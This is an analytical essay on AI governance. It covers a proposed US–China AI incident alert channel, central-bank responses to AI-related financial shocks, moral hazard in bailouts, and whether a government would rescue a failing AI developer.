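Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, which made it easier to discuss. Five days later, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation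 On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The announcements left most practical questions open. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The same week, VOA relayed a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational and that communication had relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

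On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the AI dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

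Bessent described a different result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither the published parts of the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks indicated that the incident channel had begun to work, so there is no public evidence that Shenzhen made it operational. The governments could, however, have set up a contact point without announcing it.

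An eight-week delay is not unusual. The hotline between Washington and Moscow went into service about ten weeks after the two governments agreed to it in June 1963. But both of those governments knew what a nuclear emergency was. American and Chinese officials still need to decide which AI incidents are serious enough to report, and whether a warning can include technical details that would help the other side's hackers.

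Even when a line works, the other government may not answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The chip dispute could leave AI warnings unanswered too. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen talks, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could strain relations. The channel would be safer if technical staff could use it without asking political leaders each time.

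Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026). Even with a perfect channel, warnings would directly reach only their two governments, and countries such as Kenya and Brazil would still depend on one of them to pass the warnings on.

### When an AI crisis reaches the banks

Central banks have no mandate to rescue AI developers, but they may have to respond if an AI failure or cyberattack threatens banks. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a warning about frontier AI on 7 July 2026. *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026) reports that the board said frontier models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and that financial supervisors should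 address the risk. The board also urged the EU to build its own capacity and expertise and rely less on others.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar warning to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August. According to FSB (2026), he called on governments to support the safe release of models as a priority. He also wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks, and the technology companies they depend on to be resilient.

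If a cyberattack stops a solvent bank from receiving payments, a central bank loan can let it keep paying its customers for a few days. But a loan cannot restore the bank's records of whom it owes. If the attack has destroyed those, backups and tested recovery plans would matter more than cash.

Bailey also warned about share prices. Investors have borrowed more to buy shares while prices are high and the market is concentrated in a few companies, and optimism about AI has added to the danger. If prices fall, investors who borrowed may have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further. The FSB thinks such a fall could spread across borders. Even if the crisis started with AI companies, central banks could lend to solvent banks caught up in it without lending to AI developers, which could then fail.

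### What governments lose by offering no bailout

A likely bailout would create moral hazard, as shared losses can in banking. Suppose a developer considers a project with an equal chance of gaining €10 billion or losing €12 billion. On average it would lose €1 billion, so it should refuse. If it expects the government to cover €5 billion of any loss, it would gain €1.5 billion on average, and it will go ahead. Without a bailout, investors have more reason to stop such projects.

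Refusing bailouts does not make a developer bear all the risks it creates. A company worth €50 billion that causes €200 billion of damage can lose at most €50 billion. Victims and governments, including governments that never promised support, have to cover the other €150 billion. Refusing bailouts therefore reduces financial risk-taking more reliably than it reduces dangerous experiments.

Without a lender of last resort, governments also have less to offer developers in return for compliance, but they can look for other inducements. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that AI developers already need favourable treatment from the US government on data use, electricity and permits for data centres. A home state could make some of that help conditional on outside testing or a wind-down plan. According to LawAI, the government could also attach conditions to subsidies under the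 Defense Production Act, though the money available would limit its influence.

Developers can use these benefits every day, so they may give officials more influence than the promise of an emergency loan, which matters only in a crisis. But the home state has to want to use that influence for safety, and officials competing with China may approve a data centre quickly whatever the developer's safety record. A host state can bargain over data centres on its own territory, but a developer can often build elsewhere.

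### Whether a government would rescue a large developer anyway

A government can say that it will never rescue a company and then change its mind. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, suggested a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Sam Altman, the company's head, backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht thinks OpenAI gained more from seeming too big to fail than from the prospect of a bailout. Investors and business partners who believed it was too big to fail would worry less about its debts, and politicians would be afraid to withdraw their support for AI.

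Leicht finds some truth in that impression. A failure at OpenAI could bring down share prices, which President Trump follows closely. Chipmakers, data centre builders and foreign governments have deals with the company, and all of them might ask Washington to save it. Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could easily survive OpenAI's collapse, though officials may say that they care about AI and not about OpenAI in particular.

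Even so, Leicht expects no rescue of OpenAI. The US government saved Lockheed in 1971 because it needed the company's military production, and the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in politically important states. OpenAI employs relatively few people, mostly in California. Its strategic value would also look doubtful if it had failed because customers would not pay enough for its products. He adds that other companies could take over its staff and computing capacity, and that much of the money counted in the AI boom was for data centres that had not yet been built. Finally, a bailout would be unpopular because AI is unpopular.

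His argument about assets is strong for chips and buildings but weaker for a service that hospitals use every day, because they cannot wait a month for another company to buy the data centre. The strategic argument has also changed since he wrote. In June 2026 the US government treated access to two Anthropic models as a matter of national security. The same government would find it difficult to treat a leading developer as an ordinary failed company, especially if a Chinese buyer wanted its technology.

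The financial case for rescuing a developer has also become stronger. Leicht expected a crash to hurt mainly committed institutional investors. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading publicly, so ordinary savers can lose money directly, and Bailey's warning suggests that borrowing could spread the losses. But central banks can protect the financial system without saving a developer, and public hostility remains a good reason for politicians to refuse a rescue.

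A government would therefore be more likely to save a developer's essential services than its shareholders. It could lend enough to keep the servers running for a few months, find a buyer and let investors take the losses. Past rescues suggest it would demand a lot in return. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and took a majority of the shares. In an AI rescue, officials could demand independent testing, access to records and the power to stop a model.

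Governments would gain that power only after the developer was in trouble, and only the government that paid would have it. Foreign governments could contribute in return for a say, but each would hope that another would pay, as countries with a stake in a failing bank do. A home government acting alone might keep the service running for its own hospitals and leave foreign customers to find another supplier.
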